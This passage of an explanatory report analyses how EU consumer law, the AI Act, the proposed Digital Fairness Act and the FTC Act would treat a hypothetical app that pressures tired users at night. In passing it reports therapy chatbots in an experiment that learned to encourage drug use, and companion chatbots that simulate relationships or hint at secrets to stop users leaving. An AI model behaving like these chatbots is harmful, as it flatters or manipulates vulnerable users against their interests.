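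The ban applies more plausibly to systems that affect health or children. One example in the guidelines is a game that uses AI to study each child's behaviour and hands out unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The therapy chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which learned to encourage drug use by users who wanted that encouragement, would also be hard to defend if anyone released them.

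### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) write in *Digitalregeln* that the proposal goes to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, for negotiation. It is not yet binding, and was still a proposal on 1 December, when Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) discussed it in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*. The draft would apply 12 months after entering into force and is expected to be fully in effect by 2030 at the latest.

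The European Commission argues in its explanatory memorandum that the 2005 directive predates the attention economy and personalisation. The new act would keep the directive's tests and blacklist but turn them into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It would also add nearly twenty specific duties, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Breaching any of these duties would automatically count as unfair.

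**Manipulative interfaces.** Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but Article 10 covers every trader with an online interface, including the shopping company, and requires neither intent nor significant harm. The app sends the message, so choosing when to send it is arguably part of operating the app, although the company could argue that the fault lies in the timing of the message and not in an interface.

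A blacklist would ban ten deceptive designs in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The European Commission could add to it without a new law. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the consumer law scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power but want it to cover the whole list of unfair practices, including offline ones. They also say the act is misnamed, because it regulates ordinary shops as well.

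The relation between the new act and the DSA needs work. The memorandum provides that references to the old directive will become references to the new act, so Article 25 of the DSA would not apply to practices that the new act covers. But the DSA is meant to prevail where the two overlap. A marketplace's manipulative interface could therefore be excluded from each law on the ground that the other covers it.

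Article 5(3) would keep age and credulity as sources of vulnerability, replace "mental or physical infirmity" with disability, and add any misfortune or other circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues see this as recognising that personal circumstances, as well as belonging to a category, can make consumers vulnerable.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, is more critical in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objecting that being vulnerable is apparently no longer enough to qualify for protection. Exhaustion, loneliness and money worries, the article points out, all change how people respond to pressure. The dispute is about the word "gravity". A month of insomnia might meet that standard, but one late evening probably would not, even though the app makes money from both. The drafters took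 the term from the old directive's rule on aggressive practices, where it helped to identify the worst forms of pressure, but it is now used to decide who should be protected at all.

Industry groups opposed any move towards a more flexible test. In *Digital Regulation*, Osborne Clarke argues that courts can already adapt the existing standards and that new ones could undermine legal certainty. In *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), CCIA repeats the worry that companies would have to collect more sensitive data to find out who is vulnerable.

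The draft partly addresses that worry. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the advertising uses sensitive data, such as health data. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm if the trader knows with the same certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Neither article would require traders to process more personal data to find out.

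This protects privacy, but it also lets the company deny knowing that anyone is vulnerable, because the app has never labelled anyone as tired. Article 13 does not affect the company anyway, because it does not vary its prices. Under Article 12, an authority could argue that a record of sleepless nights amounts to health data. The Court of Justice has read that category broadly, and held in 2024 that it includes what customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online. But being awake at one in the morning reveals much less about a person's health than ordering medicine does.

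A wider rule would have covered the app more directly. The preferred option in the European Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general, but Article 12 leaves it out. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC had asked for a ban on all such personalisation. Without such a ban, an authority would have to challenge the late-night message under Article 10 and prove that it is likely to manipulate.

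**Addictive features.** Article 17 would require companies to let users turn off features that can lead to compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for using an app many days in a row. In *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, 张 (2026) also lists notifications unrelated to the user's own activity and AI systems that simulate a personal relationship to keep people engaged. The latter would include companion chatbots like those De Freitas and colleagues tested. The act would also treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so an authority could challenge tactics that take people's time without selling them anything.

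Digital-rights groups mainly complain that users have to find the switch to turn such features off. The European Commission considered requiring companies to disable them by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that people can enjoy a service without wanting its owner to keep testing how to hold their attention. In the public consultation, 58 percent of those who supported EU action wanted such features to be off until the user chose them. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the act for the Greens in Parliament, expects another "stupid cookie banner". Commissioner Henna Virkkunen answers that many adults like these features, for example when learning a language.

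Both sides have some evidence. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, about 42 percent of people did not want to change how much they used their phones, while most of those who got a tool to limit their use kept using the tool. A default that people can change would respect both groups, and for those who never open the settings, it would work better than an off switch.

Domínguez de Olazábal also fears that a company could defend itself by arguing that anyone who left autoplay on had agreed to it. The draft does not make clear whether a feature with an off switch could still be unlawful under Article 10.

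ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects to the whole category. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the European Commission could cite no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that "excessive use" could describe reading a good book. The first point is a fair criticism of the word "addictive", but a law can protect people who use a service more than they intend to without treating them as ill. The comparison with books is harder to answer, because the draft has to distinguish features that keep people using a service against their wishes from features they enjoy. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) also warns that intrusive rules could push vulnerable users towards less safe services.

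The European Commission could itself impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover for infringements across much of the EU. Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, attributes these fines to a separate reform of enforcement. Article 35(6) of the draft sets the amount, while the reformed enforcement rules give the Commission the power to investigate. In cases that national authorities pursue together, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4 percent of turnover in the countries concerned.

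Such fines may not deter a small company. If the shopping app makes 550 sales a week at $40 each, its yearly turnover is about $1.14 million. A 6 percent fine would be about $69,000, far less than the $520,000 needed to deter the company when its chance of discovery is only 5 percent each year. With a reliable annual audit, even a 4 percent fine of about $46,000 would be enough. Checking apps more often would therefore deter this company more than raising the fine from 4 to 6 percent.

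Retailers also put enforcement first, though for different reasons. EuroCommerce and two other retail associations argue that existing law is largely adequate, that new rules would impose heavy costs on honest shops, and that authorities should pursue sellers outside the EU who ignore the rules. The European Commission estimates the lasting cost to businesses at €678 million a year, against €13.7 billion in benefits to consumers, including the value of their time. The Commission wants the law and these are its own forecasts, but even a tenth of the estimated benefits would exceed the estimated costs.

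### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general law on manipulative interfaces. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that matters to their decision. A false deadline would plainly qualify. When a company targets a particular group, the FTC considers what a reasonable member of that group would understand.

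If a deadline is true, the only remaining claim is unfairness. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The 34 additional regretted purchases per round come to about $71,000 a year at $40 each. The FTC can count small losses to many people as substantial, but 200 people is not many. Avoidability is the bigger problem for the FTC, because users can swipe the message away or return the goods. In reply, the FTC could cite its 1980 policy statement, under which unfairness cases target sellers who create or take advantage of an obstacle to free decision-making. It would have to persuade a court that being tired at midnight is such an obstacle and that the company took advantage of it.

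The agency's largest recent case involved more obvious obstacles. It accused Amazon of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without their consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025, a few days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

The penalty was possible because the FTC also relied on a law about online subscriptions, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence under Section 5 alone. The shopping app sells lamps and coats as single purchases, not subscriptions, so the subscription law does not apply. The company could probably keep pressing tired customers until the FTC ordered it to stop, and complying with the order might cost the company little.

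### State laws and private lawsuits

Some American states have passed narrower laws. Since November 2025, New York has required many companies that set prices with personal data to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The law does not forbid such pricing, and it would not affect the shopping app, which charges everyone the same price.

New York also requires companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, direct users to help, and remind them regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People injured by a violation of the California law can sue. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of increasing engagement,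 but legislators removed that part. A companion chatbot that hints at a secret when an adult says goodbye can therefore comply with the California law if it meets the other requirements.

Lawsuits over addictive design have gone further than these laws. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for psychological harm to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., and awarded $6 million. She said that Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a child, and according to testimony she used them for up to 16 hours a day. Her lawyers produced an internal Meta document from 2015 that, according to 张, discussed using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to keep more of them on the service.

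Her claim concerned the design of the services, which matters because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The verdict does not bind juries in the many similar cases, but it shows that one jury treated features such as recommendations as the cause of an injury. In another case, four states including California and Colorado accuse Meta of designing its services to addict minors and hiding the effects. 张 puts their demand at $1.4 trillion, which no court has awarded.

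A customer of the shopping app would have trouble with a claim like K.G.M.'s. American courts seldom award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss, and buying unwanted lamps would hardly count as a psychological injury.

### Where the shopping app would be caught

The outcome depends heavily on which version of the message an authority can prove. The table includes two things that the app does not do now but a similar one might. The entries for the Digital Fairness Act assume that lawmakers adopt it as proposed.

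| What the app does | EU consumer law today | AI Act | Proposed Digital Fairness Act | FTC Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a false deadline | Caught by the blacklist | Escapes unless the harm is significant | Caught | Caught as deception |
| Sends a true deadline to the 200 vulnerable users | Probably caught, if it works on tiredness | Probably escapes | Probably caught by Article 10 | Doubtful, because users can ignore it |
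| Sends a true deadline to all 1,000 night-time users | Doubtful | Probably escapes | Possibly caught by Article 10 | Doubtful |
| Profiles someone it knows to be 15 to choose advertisements | Judged by the effect on the average 15-year-old | Escapes unless the harm is significant | Caught by Article 12 | Depends on deception or injury |
| Charges tired users more | Depends on what it tells them and how it presses them | Probably escapes | Caught only if it knows they are vulnerable and harm is likely | Doubtful if it states the price clearly |

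An investigator can prove the false deadline by returning to the app the next morning and finding the same offer. Proving the other versions requires the company's records of who received which message and what they bought. The FTC and consumer authorities in the EU can demand such records, but they first need a reason to suspect this shop, and the users with the most to complain about may not realize that they were manipulated.
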